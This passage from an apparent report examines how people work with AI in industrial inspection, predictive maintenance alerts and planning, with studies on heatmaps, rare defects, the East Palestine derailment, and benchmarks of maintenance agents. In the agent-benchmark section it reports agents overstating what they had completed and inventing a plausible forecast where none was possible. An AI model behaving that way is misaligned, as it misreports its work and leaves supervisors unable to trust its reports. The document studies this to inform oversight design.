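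An eye tracker recorded where the participants looked. In the second experiment, they spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould when the box was misplaced, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the actual fault in 54 per cent of trials with a misplaced box, compared with 75 per cent of trials without a box. The first experiment produced the same pattern with smaller differences. Most of the extra misses therefore probably happened because people never looked at the fault, although some may have looked at it without recognising it.

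When the AI misplaced the box, participants apparently checked it, saw a sound bar, concluded that the AI was wrong and stopped searching. The resulting error is a case of algorithm aversion, not blind trust, because someone who trusted the AI blindly would have answered "faulty" and been right. The same habit works well when the AI has raised a false alarm. In those trials, the boxes nearly halved the time people spent on the rest of the mould in the second experiment, and errors did not increase. But a false alarm and a misplaced box look identical at first, since both put a box around a sound bar, so the inspector has to search the other 80 bars to tell them apart.

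People made only slightly more errors with misplaced boxes (54.1 per cent) than when the AI missed the fault altogether (50.9 per cent), but they lost the benefit of a correct warning.

Overall the boxes still helped, cutting the error rate across all trials from 14.3 to 8.7 per cent in the first experiment and from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent in the second. On moulds that the AI correctly called faulty, a well-placed box in the second experiment lowered the error rate by 30.8 percentage points and a misplaced one raised it by 24.8. At those rates, boxes would reduce misses as long as no more than about 55 per cent of them were misplaced. A plant shouldn't rely on that figure, because people's behaviour changes with the quality of the boxes. Müller and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people depended more on more reliable cues, and so made more errors when a cue was wrong. The AI in the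 chocolate task was right only 70 per cent of the time. If boxes were right 99 per cent of the time, each misplaced one might cause more errors.

### Heatmaps in other settings

The Siemens and chocolate-mould studies tested different things, so their seemingly opposite results may not conflict. The Siemens heatmap and score both came from comparing a board with faultless ones, so they were likely to agree. Many other systems use a separate method to explain a finished prediction, and that method can mark the wrong area even when the prediction is correct. Senoner and colleagues did not report separate results for well-placed and misplaced heatmaps, so we cannot estimate the harm from a misplaced one using the experiment in Zug.

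Senoner and colleagues also ran their experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps again raised balanced accuracy, from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent. Radiologists with heatmaps followed correct predictions more often, but overruled only 50.8 per cent of wrong ones, compared with 57.7 per cent without heatmaps. The AI again made five mistakes, so the comparison of overruling rates is weak, but it does not support the idea that heatmaps generally help experts catch an AI's errors.

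*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024), a wider review by Romy Müller, who led the chocolate study, had similar findings. It covered 68 user studies of saliency maps, the technical name for this kind of heatmap. Heatmaps sometimes improved performance, but many studies found no effect and some found harm. When people judged the image itself, as inspectors do, heatmaps usually helped only where the AI was right. They usually helped where the AI was wrong if the task was to judge the AI, for example by assessing whether its prediction was correct. Heatmaps may therefore do more to help engineers find a model's mistakes when testing it before installation than to help inspectors find them on the line.

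*Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection* (Aharari, 2026) proposes showing explanations only when they are needed in two food-packing systems, one that checks trays of frozen seafood and one that monitors oxygen indicators on a conveyor. When the system's confidence is above 90 per cent, the operator would see only the result and a few basic figures. Between 60 and 90 per cent, the operator would see a subtle overlay. Below 60 per cent, or below 90 per cent if an error would be serious, the screen would show the full evidence.

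The proposal should reduce clutter on a fast line, but the operator would see the least evidence when the AI is confidently wrong, even when the risk is high. Highlights may also be least accurate when the AI is unsure, which is when this design displays them most prominently. Aharari outlines how to evaluate the design but reports no trial with operators.

### When defects are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, using a laboratory task that resembled baggage screening. Volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did, although the targets were no harder to see.

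One likely reason is that a person who almost never finds anything learns to stop searching sooner. Another likely reason is that she comes to expect odd-looking items to be harmless, so she demands stronger evidence before reporting one. Both habits save time and usually lead to the right decision, which makes them hard to train away.

Even experienced people seem to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added mammograms with known results to the normal work of a screening service, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

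The fault rate was 14 per cent in the Siemens experiment and 66 per cent in the chocolate experiments. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that their workers would normally see fewer defects, but they expect little effect on their findings because both groups inspected the same images. This supports the comparison between the groups at 14 per cent, but it does not show that the heatmap would help equally at 1 per cent, or that inspectors would still detect 93 per cent of defects.

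A lower fault rate also means that a larger share of the AI's warnings are false. In Zug the AI flagged 29 boards, and 26 of them were defective. If the same AI, with the same error rates, inspected 10,000 boards of which 100 were defective, it would flag about 93 defective boards and 173 sound ones. Only 35 per cent of its warnings would be correct. Workers used to false warnings might well dismiss more of the true ones. The Siemens results don't show how far a heatmap would prevent this.

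The relevant fault rate is the rate among the items the inspector sees, which can be much higher than the rate for the whole line. Müller and colleagues point out that a high rate may be normal if people review only images the AI is uncertain about. In the CERN system, for example, about six in ten of the images selected for inspection contained an anomaly. An inspector who checks every board, or a random sample of those the AI has accepted, will see far fewer faults. The same person may therefore be reliable at one station and miss many defects at another. Widening the review band to include more low-risk items can also cause an inspector to miss more defects, because a larger share of the products she sees will be sound.

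Long shifts are a separate problem. Bainbridge put the limit of effective visual attention at about half an hour when little happens. At five seconds each, the 200 boards in the Siemens study take about 17 minutes, so its results describe fairly fresh inspectors. An eight-hour shift at that pace would mean more than 5,000 boards. Both studies also removed participants who had stopped inspecting properly. One was a Siemens worker who approved everything, and the other was a student-pool volunteer who fell asleep while inspecting chocolate. Removing them is reasonable when comparing two displays, but a plant's escape rate has to include the defects such people miss.

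### Test defects, breaks and judging first

One remedy is to put known defects into the inspector's queue. Airport screening software does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. This is fairly cheap for a plant that inspects images on a screen, and it doesn't require planting defective products that could accidentally reach a customer.

Raising the fault rate substantially takes many test items, though. If 5 of 1,000 boards are defective, the plant must add about 106 defective images to bring the rate up to 10 per cent. To reach 50 per cent it must add 990, which almost doubles the work. Showing test items in short bursts may be more efficient. Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), and most failed. However, a brief period with many targets and immediate feedback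 kept people more willing to report targets in the long stretches that followed. This is also likely to produce more false rejects, so the plant needs to weigh missed defects against false rejects before it adopts the method.

Test defects also show how many defects each inspector misses, and this second use may be more valuable than the first. The plant otherwise learns this figure only from later tests or complaints. For both uses, the test items have to resemble real defects. If they are too obvious, inspectors will learn to spot the tests, and their scores will overstate how well they catch real defects.

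Breaks reduce tiredness, but when defects are rare, even a rested inspector will tend to end her search early because she expects to find none. Five minutes' rest after every 30 minutes of inspection would take up a seventh of the working time, although switching to another task instead of resting would recover some of it. Neither the Siemens nor the chocolate experiment tested breaks, so the case for them relies on general research into attention.

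The third remedy is to have the inspector record her own verdict before she sees the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar designs on lay people making choices about food with an AI's help. The designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced it most.

Inspection may benefit less from this method. The Siemens workers' main mistake was overruling correct advice, and an inspector who has already judged a product sound may be even less willing to change her mind. She would also have to search the whole product without a highlight, which took 3.4 seconds in the second chocolate experiment, against 2.2 with boxes. But the plant can use the first verdicts to measure how well its inspectors do without the AI, which the experiment in Zug could not establish. Using the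 method on only a sample of items would provide this measurement and take much less time.

### When two judges beat the better one

An inspector may do better with AI advice than without it and still do worse than the AI alone. The largest synthesis on whether people improve on the AI is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two in tasks that required a decision, as inspection does, and in tasks where the AI was better than people. They tended to do better than either alone where people were better than the AI.

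Medical reviews often sound more optimistic because they use a different baseline, people working without AI. In the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 76 of the 87 studies that compared people with and without AI reported positive results. This is compatible with the findings of Vaccaro and colleagues, because an AI can improve a doctor's or an inspector's work and still perform better alone.

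Simple arithmetic explains why a good AI is hard to improve on. Each time a person overrules a wrong prediction, the pair gains a correct decision. Each time she overrules a correct one, it loses one. Suppose the AI is right with probability a, and she overrules a share w of its wrong predictions and a share r of its correct ones. The pair makes fewer errors than the AI only if

(1 − a) × w > a × r.

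The Siemens AI was right 195 times and wrong five times, so the condition is 5w > 195r, or r < w/39. Even a worker who corrected all five mistakes would make the result worse if she overruled more than about 2.6 per cent of the correct predictions. The radiologists' AI was right 45 times and wrong five times, so their limit is w/9. The table applies the condition to all six groups that had AI advice.

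| Group | Wrong predictions overruled | Correct predictions overruled | Limit for beating the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens workers, score only | 86.4% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| Siemens workers, heatmap | 96.9% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Lay people, score only | 65.8% | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| Lay people, heatmap | 79.1% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Radiologists, score only | 57.7% | 27.6% | 6.4% |
| Radiologists, heatmap | 50.8% | 17.9% | 5.6% |

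Only the Siemens workers with heatmaps stayed within the limit. The other groups corrected between half and nearly nine-tenths of the AI's mistakes but still added more errors than they removed. The limit becomes stricter as the AI improves. If the AI were right 99.5 per cent of the time, even an inspector who corrected all its mistakes could overrule only about one in 200 correct predictions without lowering overall accuracy.

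The condition counts all errors equally. The radiologists made about two or more times as many errors as the AI, but they detected 90.4 per cent of the X-rays with lesions, compared with 71.4 per cent for the AI. If a missed lesion is much worse than a false alarm, the radiologists may well have been the better judges.

The value of a second judge also depends on how common defects are. As in the previous section, an escape costs 500, a false reject 20 and a review 2. In this example, the fallible inspector, who misses 20 per cent of defects and rejects 5 per cent of sound items, judges every board without seeing the AI's verdict. The plant rejects a board if either the inspector or the AI rejects it. If their errors are independent, together they miss 1.4 per cent of defects and reject 6.7 per cent of sound boards.

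On the 200 Siemens boards, 28 of them defective, the AI alone would cost 1,060 and the pair about 830, including 400 for the reviews. If only two boards were defective, the AI alone would cost about 140 and the pair about 680. The second judge would create many false rejects and find hardly any extra defects. Even the estimate of 830 is optimistic, because both the person and the AI are likely to miss a faint or tiny defect.

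## Maintenance staff who act on failure predictions

Unlike inspectors, who judge products that are already sound or defective, maintenance staff judge predictions about machines that are still running. If they act on a prediction, they may never learn whether it was right. Failures are also rare among well-kept machines, so maintenance staff face the same problems that rare defects cause for inspectors, often more severely.

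### From sensor reading to work order

In a hypothetical factory, a vibration sensor on a cooling-water pump's bearing housing normally reads about 2 millimetres per second, but over a week the reading climbs to 4. A model uses this reading and the bearing's temperature and age to estimate a 25 per cent probability of failure within 30 days. The plant's alert limit is 20 per cent, so the software sends an alert to a reliability engineer.

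She triages the alert, deciding how urgent it is and what should happen next. She has to rule out causes other than wear, such as a loose sensor or operators running the pump faster than usual. She also checks the maintenance history, because a fitter who changed the coupling last week may have left the shaft out of line. She can then close the alert, keep watching the pump, send someone to inspect it or order a shutdown.

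If the person reviewing the alert asks for an inspection, a technician takes a reading with a hand-held instrument and looks for metal particles in the grease. If he finds damage, a planner writes a work order that lists the job, parts, people and date, and schedules the repair around production. Afterwards, the technician records what he found and did. A loose sensor can cause a false alert that sends a technician to the pump unnecessarily, and a correct prediction can fail to lead to a timely repair because the store has no spare bearing.

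In some organisations, alerts go straight to the technicians. *When to Care* (Röhl, 2023) describes the technicians who maintain railway switches (the movable rails that send a train onto another track) for Swiss Federal Railways. A diagnostic system measures the electric current needed to move a switch and compares it with a reference value. A higher current suggests dirt, too little oil or an obstruction. The system then creates a ticket with a priority from 1 (most urgent) to 4 and sends it to the technicians on call through an online platform. The technicians therefore do much of the triage when they are already on their way to the track.

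### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose ten of a plant's 1,000 machines will fail this month. The plant's prediction model flags 90 per cent of those ten and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990. Maintenance staff get nine true alerts and about 50 false ones, and one machine fails without warning. Only 15 per cent of the alerts are true, although the model classifies 95 per cent of the machines correctly.

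The reason is low prevalence, as it was for the circuit boards with rare defects. Catching all ten failures would raise the share of true alerts only from 15 to 17 per cent. For half the alerts to be true, the model could wrongly flag no more than about nine of the 990 sound machines.

The number of false alerts also depends on how often the software scores each machine. The 5 per cent in this example covers a whole month. If a vendor quotes 5 per cent for a score that the software calculates every day, the plant can expect about 50 false alerts a day, or nearly 1,500 a month, for the same ten failures.

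The model may still be worth using. Following up 59 alerts finds nine failures, so the checks pay for themselves if preventing a breakdown saves more than about six and a half times the cost of a check. A quick extra check can also remove most of the false alerts. If a hand-held measurement confirms 90 per cent of the true alerts and only 10 per cent of the false ones, about eight true and five false alerts remain, but the plant misses nearly one more failure. This works only if the extra check adds information. An engineer who looks again at the vibration curve that the model used will probably repeat many of its mistakes.

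### How staff learn to ignore alerts

A technician who handles five of these alerts a month has a 43 per cent chance of finding no fault in any of them. If he dismissed every alert unread, he would be right 85 per cent of the time. He will very likely start to respond more slowly and look less closely. This habit is hard to correct because a wasted visit takes an hour out of his day, while dismissing a true alert may lead to a breakdown weeks later, on someone else's shift. If it does, he has committed the error of algorithm aversion, even though nearly all his other dismissals were correct.

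The evidence on behaviour is weaker than the arithmetic. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026) cites earlier work on press lines and heavy industry in which maintenance alerts improved operators' awareness of what was happening, but false alarms quickly eroded their confidence. These findings support the general direction of the effect but don't establish how many false alerts a plant's staff will tolerate, which presumably depends on how much work each one causes.

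Raising the alert limit reduces false alerts, but a machine close to failure may then stay just below the limit. A common compromise is to divide alerts into urgent and less urgent ones. This helps staff notice the urgent alerts but makes the others easier to overlook, which was an important factor in the best-documented case of a missed bearing alert.

### East Palestine

On 3 February 2023, a wheel bearing overheated and failed on a Norfolk Southern freight train in East Palestine, Ohio. Thirty-eight cars derailed, including 11 tank cars carrying hazardous materials. Three of the tank cars broke open and fed a fire. About 2,100 residents had to leave their homes for five days, according to a 2024 investigation report by the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US railway safety regulator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigated the accident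 separately.

The railway had heat detectors beside the track, which used infrared sensors to measure the surface of each bearing as a train passed. The last three gave these readings for the bearing that failed:

| Time | Detector | Temperature above the surrounding air | Who received an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:47 pm | Sebring | 38°F (21°C) | Nobody |
| 8:13 pm | Salem | 103°F (57°C) | One analyst |
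| 8:52 pm | East Palestine | 253°F (141°C) | Train crew and analyst |

A reading more than 200°F above the surrounding air triggered an "absolute" alert, which went to the crew by radio and to the analyst as an electronic message. A "non-critical" alert went only to the analyst. It could result from a reading between 170 and 200°F, a difference of 115°F between the two bearings on an axle, or a rise across several detectors. An algorithm of the last kind flagged the jump at Salem. This was a statistical alert system whose limits and rules were set by people rather than learned from past failures. The accident therefore shows what can happen to an early alert after the software sends it, but offers little evidence about how well learned models predict.

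The analyst worked alone, from home, on a 12-hour shift, and watched the alerts from the railway's entire network. At 8:13 pm the analyst was occupied with three absolute alerts from other trains and did not notice the message about the bearing. The train ran on for another 41 minutes. When the radio warning reached the crew at 8:53:19, the engineer was already slowing for a red signal, and the train derailed 64 seconds later.

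It is tempting to stop at the missed message, but at least four things went wrong, and they call for different remedies.

FRA staff took part in tests of the last three detectors and found that they performed as designed. Yet a security camera on a nearby building filmed fire and sparks coming from the bearing as it passed Salem, where the detector registered only 103°F. The railway had no access to the footage at the time. In *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024), the NTSB cites the difficulty of accurately measuring the temperature inside a bearing. The detectors measured the outside of the bearing correctly, so better calibration would not have solved this.

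The thresholds and the distance between detectors left little room for an early warning. The reading at Salem was 67°F below the lowest fixed limit, and the next detector was 19 miles away. If the temperature rose evenly between the two, it passed 170°F at about 8:30 and 200°F at about 8:38. An extra detector halfway would have shown roughly 178°F, which would only have sent another non-critical alert to the same busy analyst. A failing bearing may well heat up faster towards the end, in which case the halfway reading would have been lower. Lower limits would have alerted the crew sooner, but they would also have stopped more trains with sound bearings.

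The FRA concluded that having only one analyst on duty may have contributed to the missed alert. The way the system divided the alerts made this worse. The analyst was the only person who received the Salem alert, but was busy with alerts about the other three trains, whose crews had also received radio warnings.

A second analyst might still have changed nothing, because the procedure for this type of alert did not require analysts to stop the train, according to both the NTSB and the FRA. The NTSB's full report describes the required response as continued monitoring. The FRA's account adds that the analyst had to talk to the train crew and e-mail the operations centre, with no deadline for either. A call to the crew might have prompted someone to look at the bearing. Only another type of alert, for a bearing that several detectors had shown to be running hot, required an inspection. The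 FRA thinks the crew might have found the failing bearing if the rules had required a stop after the Salem alert.

The analyst was in the loop for that alert, in the strict sense, because it could not lead to the train stopping unless the analyst acted. The procedures had no step for passing an unanswered alert to somebody else. A rule that sent it to the crew after five minutes would have left them about 35 minutes to stop and look. Such a rule would add little work on a quiet evening and would matter most on a busy one. How busy the evening is also affects how much responsibility the person on duty can fairly carry.

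### What a replaced wheelset proves

Some railways also use acoustic detectors, which analyse the noise of passing bearings for signs of a flaw. A flaw can become audible well before the bearing overheats, so staff may have time to plan a repair instead of stopping a train. The FRA describes these detectors as a newer technology, installed in only a limited number of places.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a railway gets 1,000 acoustic alerts in a year and replaces 790 wheelsets (an axle with its wheels and bearings) as a result. This replacement rate of 79 per cent doesn't measure how many alerts were right, so it can't be compared directly with the 15 per cent of alerts that were true in the plant with 1,000 machines.

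The railway replaced the wheelsets in response to the alerts, so the figure measures how often it acted and doesn't show that the detector was accurate. If the railway's rules required a replacement after every alert, even a detector that picked bearings at random would have a perfect record. The other 210 alerts were not necessarily false, since several may have concerned the same wheelset.

The railway would learn more by opening the old bearings. Suppose a workshop examined all 790 wheelsets and found damage in 80 per cent. The railway would still need to know how common such damage was among bearings of similar age that had set off no alert. The alerts would be very informative if that figure were 10 per cent, but hardly better than chance if it were 75 per cent. Even a damaged bearing might have run safely until its next routine inspection, so finding damage doesn't prove that the replacement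 prevented a failure. A count of alerts also leaves out every bearing that failed without one.

Replacing many sound wheelsets could still be sensible, because a wheelset costs far less than a derailment. But a manager can't judge from the replacement rate whether the detectors are good, since a replaced wheelset may have been sound. The same ambiguity causes problems when training a model on repair records.

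### When staff accept a prediction

Staff may complete a repair without believing the alert. In 2017, Röhl accompanied the Zurich switch technicians as they set out for a low-priority alert in the suburb of Thalwil, but they had to turn back for an urgent fault at the central station. By the time they drove out again, the system no longer reported a fault in Thalwil. They cleaned and oiled the switch anyway, since doing something seemed better than doing nothing. A veteran colleague later told them that a crew had serviced the same switch a few days before, and that he feared the servicing was disrupting the diagnostic system.

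Staff acted on the alert and completed the job, but they doubted that there had been a fault and did not know whether their work had helped or would cause the next alert. Plants that measure acceptance by the share of completed tickets will count such alerts as accepted and miss that staff doubted them.

Röhl attributes the technicians' distrust partly to a disagreement about what counts as a problem. The engineers who develop the system want to prevent a stuck switch from disrupting the network. The technicians get a ticket both for a stuck switch and for one that has become a little harder to move, often long before they would have gone out on their own judgement. They also felt less responsible for a component when only the system's developer could see how it was diagnosed. An accuracy figure doesn't measure this loss of responsibility, which matters because the railway also depended on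 technicians who went back after their shift to look for a common cause behind separate faults.

Ethnography of this kind can show how distrust grows in daily work, which a survey would probably miss, but not how common the distrust is or whether the system reduced the number of stuck switches. The diagnostic system compared the current with a reference value, and its developers still hoped to add machine learning, so technicians may react differently to present-day models.

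Researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology approached acceptance from the side of the person who has to decide. Van Oudenhoven, Van de Calseyde and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0*, started from repeated reports that decision-makers refuse to use the advice of predictive systems. They reviewed research on acceptance in other fields, drew ten propositions from it about how predictive maintenance changes people's work, and asked six experts from universities and industry how relevant each one was. They identified four factors that help adoption:

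- trust between the decision-maker and the model, or the people who made it
- control over the decision
- enough mental capacity to deal with the advice
- a sensible allocation of decisions within the organisation

The list is useful because only the first factor is mainly about the model. A planner may not act on an accurate prediction if they have no time to read it or no authority to stop the machine. The analyst at Norfolk Southern was short of time, and the procedures did not require the train to be stopped in response to the alert. But six interviews can show only that the propositions seem relevant to people who know the field. They do not measure how much acceptance would rise if a plant gave its planners more control. Acceptance is also not always desirable, since a planner who follows all 59 alerts in the earlier example accepts 50 false ones.

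Explanations are a popular way to build trust, and Apak tested them in the laboratory. Three experienced press operators from a car plant worked at a simulated control panel, with four faults based on data from a real hydraulic press. One version of the panel showed only warnings and error codes, while the other also showed the likely cause, the system's confidence level and what to do about the fault. The operators worked harder to make sense of the warnings on the plainer panel, and their trust fluctuated, so that they sometimes relied on the system and sometimes hesitated to follow it. Their trust was steadier with the fuller panel, and they understood the situation better.

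With three participants, these are observations rather than measured effects, as Apak acknowledges. Each operator also saw the same four faults on both panels, so what they learned on one could have helped them on the other. Because the fuller panel also recommended a repair, the operators may have benefited more from that instruction than from the explanation.

A wrong explanation could do harm in maintenance, as misplaced boxes did with the chocolate moulds. If a display identifies the bearing as the cause when the real cause is a bent shaft, a technician may find the bearing sound and dismiss a correct alert. Apak's test did not examine this. None of the three studies measured the most important outcome for a plant, whether machines break down less often when staff accept more predictions.

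### Agents that diagnose faults and draft work orders

Language-model agents are an obvious choice for handling alerts that arrive faster than people can triage them. In these systems, a language model chooses a step, such as querying a database or running a diagnostic program, and uses the result to choose the next. The survey *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) describes maintenance agents that find the root cause of a fault, schedule repairs, coordinate spare parts and route work orders to staff. In the chiller case mentioned earlier, *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* found seasonal patterns in past work orders and identified jobs that staff could combine into one visit.

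Tests of AI agents for maintenance have multiplied since 2025. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contains 141 tasks, written with reliability engineers, about four chillers and two air-handling units in data centres. The agents could draw on 2.3 million sensor readings and about 4,200 past work orders. The best model, GPT-4.1, completed 65 per cent of the tasks when it could choose each step after seeing the result of the previous one, but only 38 per cent when it had to plan all the steps in advance. Two smaller models did well at reading sensors and matching faults to them, but one completed only two of the 36 work-order tasks and the other only seven.

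Some of the mistakes in that test would be hard for a supervisor to notice. In one task, an agent has to forecast how much energy a chiller will use in a given week. It should report that there is too little data for a forecast, because the chiller had been switched off and its recorded power was zero throughout. An agent that gave a plausible number would appear to have completed the task. An automated analysis of 881 recorded runs found 122 cases of agents overstating what they had completed. Patel and colleagues also found that agents often failed to ask for clarification. When the specialised agents were allowed to question the agent in charge, one model's completion rate rose from 59 to 66 per cent.

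Those models are now more than a year old, and newer tests report higher scores. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PHMForge*, gave agents 99 tasks on equipment such as bearings, motors, aircraft engines and batteries, with 39 diagnostic and planning tools. The best combination of model and software solved 80.8 per cent. That is a different test, so the two figures don't measure progress directly. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), a review of such benchmarks, argues that the headline score matters less than how far it drops when conditions change:

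| Change in the PHMForge test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Vague questions, as an operator might put them | 80.6% | 48.6% |
| Motors instead of bearings | 84.1% | 42.7% |
| No specialised tools | 80.8% | 25% |

Success also fell by 21.3 points when agents had to find the right data themselves. A plant that supplies clean data and precise questions might get the higher success rates, but a technician who types "pump 4 sounds odd again" will probably get something closer to the lower ones. Even the higher rates may overstate how well the agents would handle real faults, because Li and colleagues revised or dropped any task that their own tools could not solve.

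The remaining errors matter for work orders. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) describes a version of AssetOpsBench with 467 tasks, where errors cluster in counting across documents, combining data from several sources and following unstated links between pieces of equipment. Deciding whether to repair or replace a pump requires these skills, since someone has to count its past failures and check what else depends on it. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026) uses a simulated appliance to examine how efficiently agents reach a diagnosis. Efficiency matters because a needless test can take an hour of a technician's time even if the final diagnosis is right.

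Agents can also build the failure predictor. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) gave agents two hours to write a predictor using data from one group of machines, then ran it on machines the agents had never seen, across 24 public data sets. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest agent, cut error by an average of 43 per cent relative to a simple baseline and mostly outperformed published methods, but five of its 58 predictors were worse than the baseline. Two smaller models that a plant could run on its own computers did much worse, which is a drawback where data may not leave the site. Whoever approves such a predictor can't rely on the agent's own report and needs results from machines the agent did not see.

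### What a person approves

The plant has to decide when an agent must wait for a person. It could require approval for every step. On AssetOpsBench, GPT-4.1 took about six steps per task when it chose them one by one. At that rate, the 59 monthly alerts in the earlier example would need about 350 approvals. At a minute each, these would take about six hours a month, which one planner could manage. If the model scored the machines daily and produced 50 alerts a day, the planner would have 300 approvals a day. These would take five hours a day and create the conditions for approval fatigue.

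The greater weakness of this option is that approving each request separately can miss the most common kind of error. Li and colleagues found that most failures came from orchestration, where an agent makes valid calls to its tools but puts them in the wrong order, ignores how one depends on another or stops too early. Each request can look reasonable to the person who approves it. For example, an agent might correctly read the vibration data, look up the spare part and draft the order without checking whether the pump was running at an unusual speed. The planner is more likely to notice the missing check if she sees all the steps together when the draft work order is ready.

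A more workable arrangement is probably to let the agent read data and run calculations freely, but require approval before it orders parts, sends a technician or takes a machine out of service. The planner should see the actual sensor curve and past work orders, since agents sometimes overstate what they have done. These recommendations are inferences from how agents fail. The benchmarks test agents working alone, so they don't show how many wrong drafts a planner would catch.

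Her task will also change as the agents improve. If about one draft in five is wrong, as the best PHMForge result would suggest, she often has reason to read carefully. If one in 200 is wrong, she is likely to miss a larger share of the errors, as inspectors do when defects are rare.

Approving work orders also doesn't show the planner the alerts that the agent dismisses. Suppose the agent drafts nine orders from the 59 alerts and dismisses the other 50, one of which was true. If she checks ten of the dismissed alerts at random, she has a one in five chance of finding the machine that is about to fail.

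## Planners and workers who change an algorithm's plan

Maintenance planners mostly accept or refuse a draft work order, but people who plan stock, production or packing often replace the software's figure with their own. These changes may add information the software lacks, correct for a badly chosen objective, or just add noise.

### Three reasons for the same change

Suppose software plans 100 bottles of sun cream for a shop next week, and the planner raises the figure to about 120. She may have information the software lacks, for instance that the shop next door will be closed.

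A planner may also disagree with the objective function. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anything from 70 to 130 bottles, and the software orders 100 because it treats one bottle too many and one too few as equally bad. If a lost sale costs the shop four times as much as an unsold bottle, the shop should order 118, the point at which the chance of needing another bottle falls to one in five. A planner who orders 118 is using the same demand forecast as the software, but her plan is better because it accounts for the higher cost of a lost sale. Production schedulers face the same problem when the software counts late orders but not the time it takes to clean a tank between black paint and white.

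Or she may just have a feeling that sun cream will sell well, in which case her change adds noise.

The override looks much the same in the database in all these cases, but the remedies differ. The plant can supply a missing fact as data, but it should correct a wrong objective once in the algorithm, so that planners don't have to override the plan every week. An analyst who checks only forecast accuracy could easily confuse the two problems, and would count the order of 118 as a mistake because demand does average 100.

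### Merchants who overrode stocking decisions

Even well-kept records may not show whether an override helped. If a shop stocks the 100 bottles its software recommended and sells them all, its sales records don't show whether more customers wanted one. The software's figure therefore looks perfect, and a planner's rejected request for 130 looks unnecessary. A field experiment avoids much of this problem by comparing results when planners can override the software with results when they can't.

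Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a retailer of car spare parts, where merchants could override the decisions of a data-driven tool (*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*). On average, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. They increased it for products in the growth stage of their life cycle but reduced it for mature and declining products.

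The length of the sales record is a likely explanation. A part for a recent car model has little history for the tool to learn from, and a merchant may know that many of these cars will soon be old enough to need it. She has much less to add for a brake pad that has sold steadily for ten years. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, is consistent with this explanation. Managers there improved forecasts by overriding selectively when historical data were limited or the environment was very uncertain, but they could do harm when stakeholders pressured them or their incentives were misaligned.

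Kesavan and Kushwaha measured profit, so a merchant who sensibly corrected a wrong objective would have improved the result. This makes the average loss harder to dismiss than a loss of forecast accuracy would be. However, the finding comes from one retailer, and a company whose products are mostly new might see an average gain.

Managers can change the timing of an order as well as its quantity. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), another field experiment, found that store managers kept postponing orders when the system recommended one, and rushed to order when it didn't. A manager who orders the recommended quantity three days late can still run out of stock, so a company that logs only changes in quantity will miss part of the problem.

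### Packers who took a larger box

Alibaba's warehouse workers receive instructions from an algorithm on which items to pack, in what order and in which box. The algorithm is designed to use the space in each box efficiently. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, typically by switching to a larger box, and that this took extra time.

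Packers' departures from an algorithm's instructions can be divided into two kinds. In an information deviation, the worker finds a better solution using information the algorithm lacks, such as that a fragile item needs padding. In a complexity deviation, she is unwilling or unable to follow the instruction exactly, perhaps because the items fit the box only in one awkward arrangement. Complexity deviations suggest a fault in the algorithm's objective, which includes how full the boxes are but not the packer's time, although they can also look like carelessness.

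Sun and colleagues redesigned the algorithm to anticipate these departures. A machine-learning model predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and the algorithm adjusted its instructions for those packages. They tested the new algorithm from 27 August to 9 September 2018 with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, randomly assigning orders to the new or the original algorithm. Among the packages the model flagged, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent.

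Switching fell partly by definition, because a worker who takes the larger box no longer departs from the plan when the new algorithm prescribes it. Packing time is the more convincing measure. There were 57 fewer switches for every 1,000 of these packages, so if the whole time saving came from avoiding them, each switch had been adding about 80 per cent of a normal packing time. This is plausible if the worker has to empty one box and start again with another. Some of the saving may also have come from workers who would have managed with the smaller box but found a larger one quicker to fill.

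Under the original algorithm, about seven in ten of these packages did not move to a larger box. Prescribing a larger box for them uses more cardboard and van space, which the company has to weigh against the time saved. WashU Olin's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) reports that the redesign could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year. This figure is a projection, since the trial lasted two weeks.

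### Forecasts moved up and down

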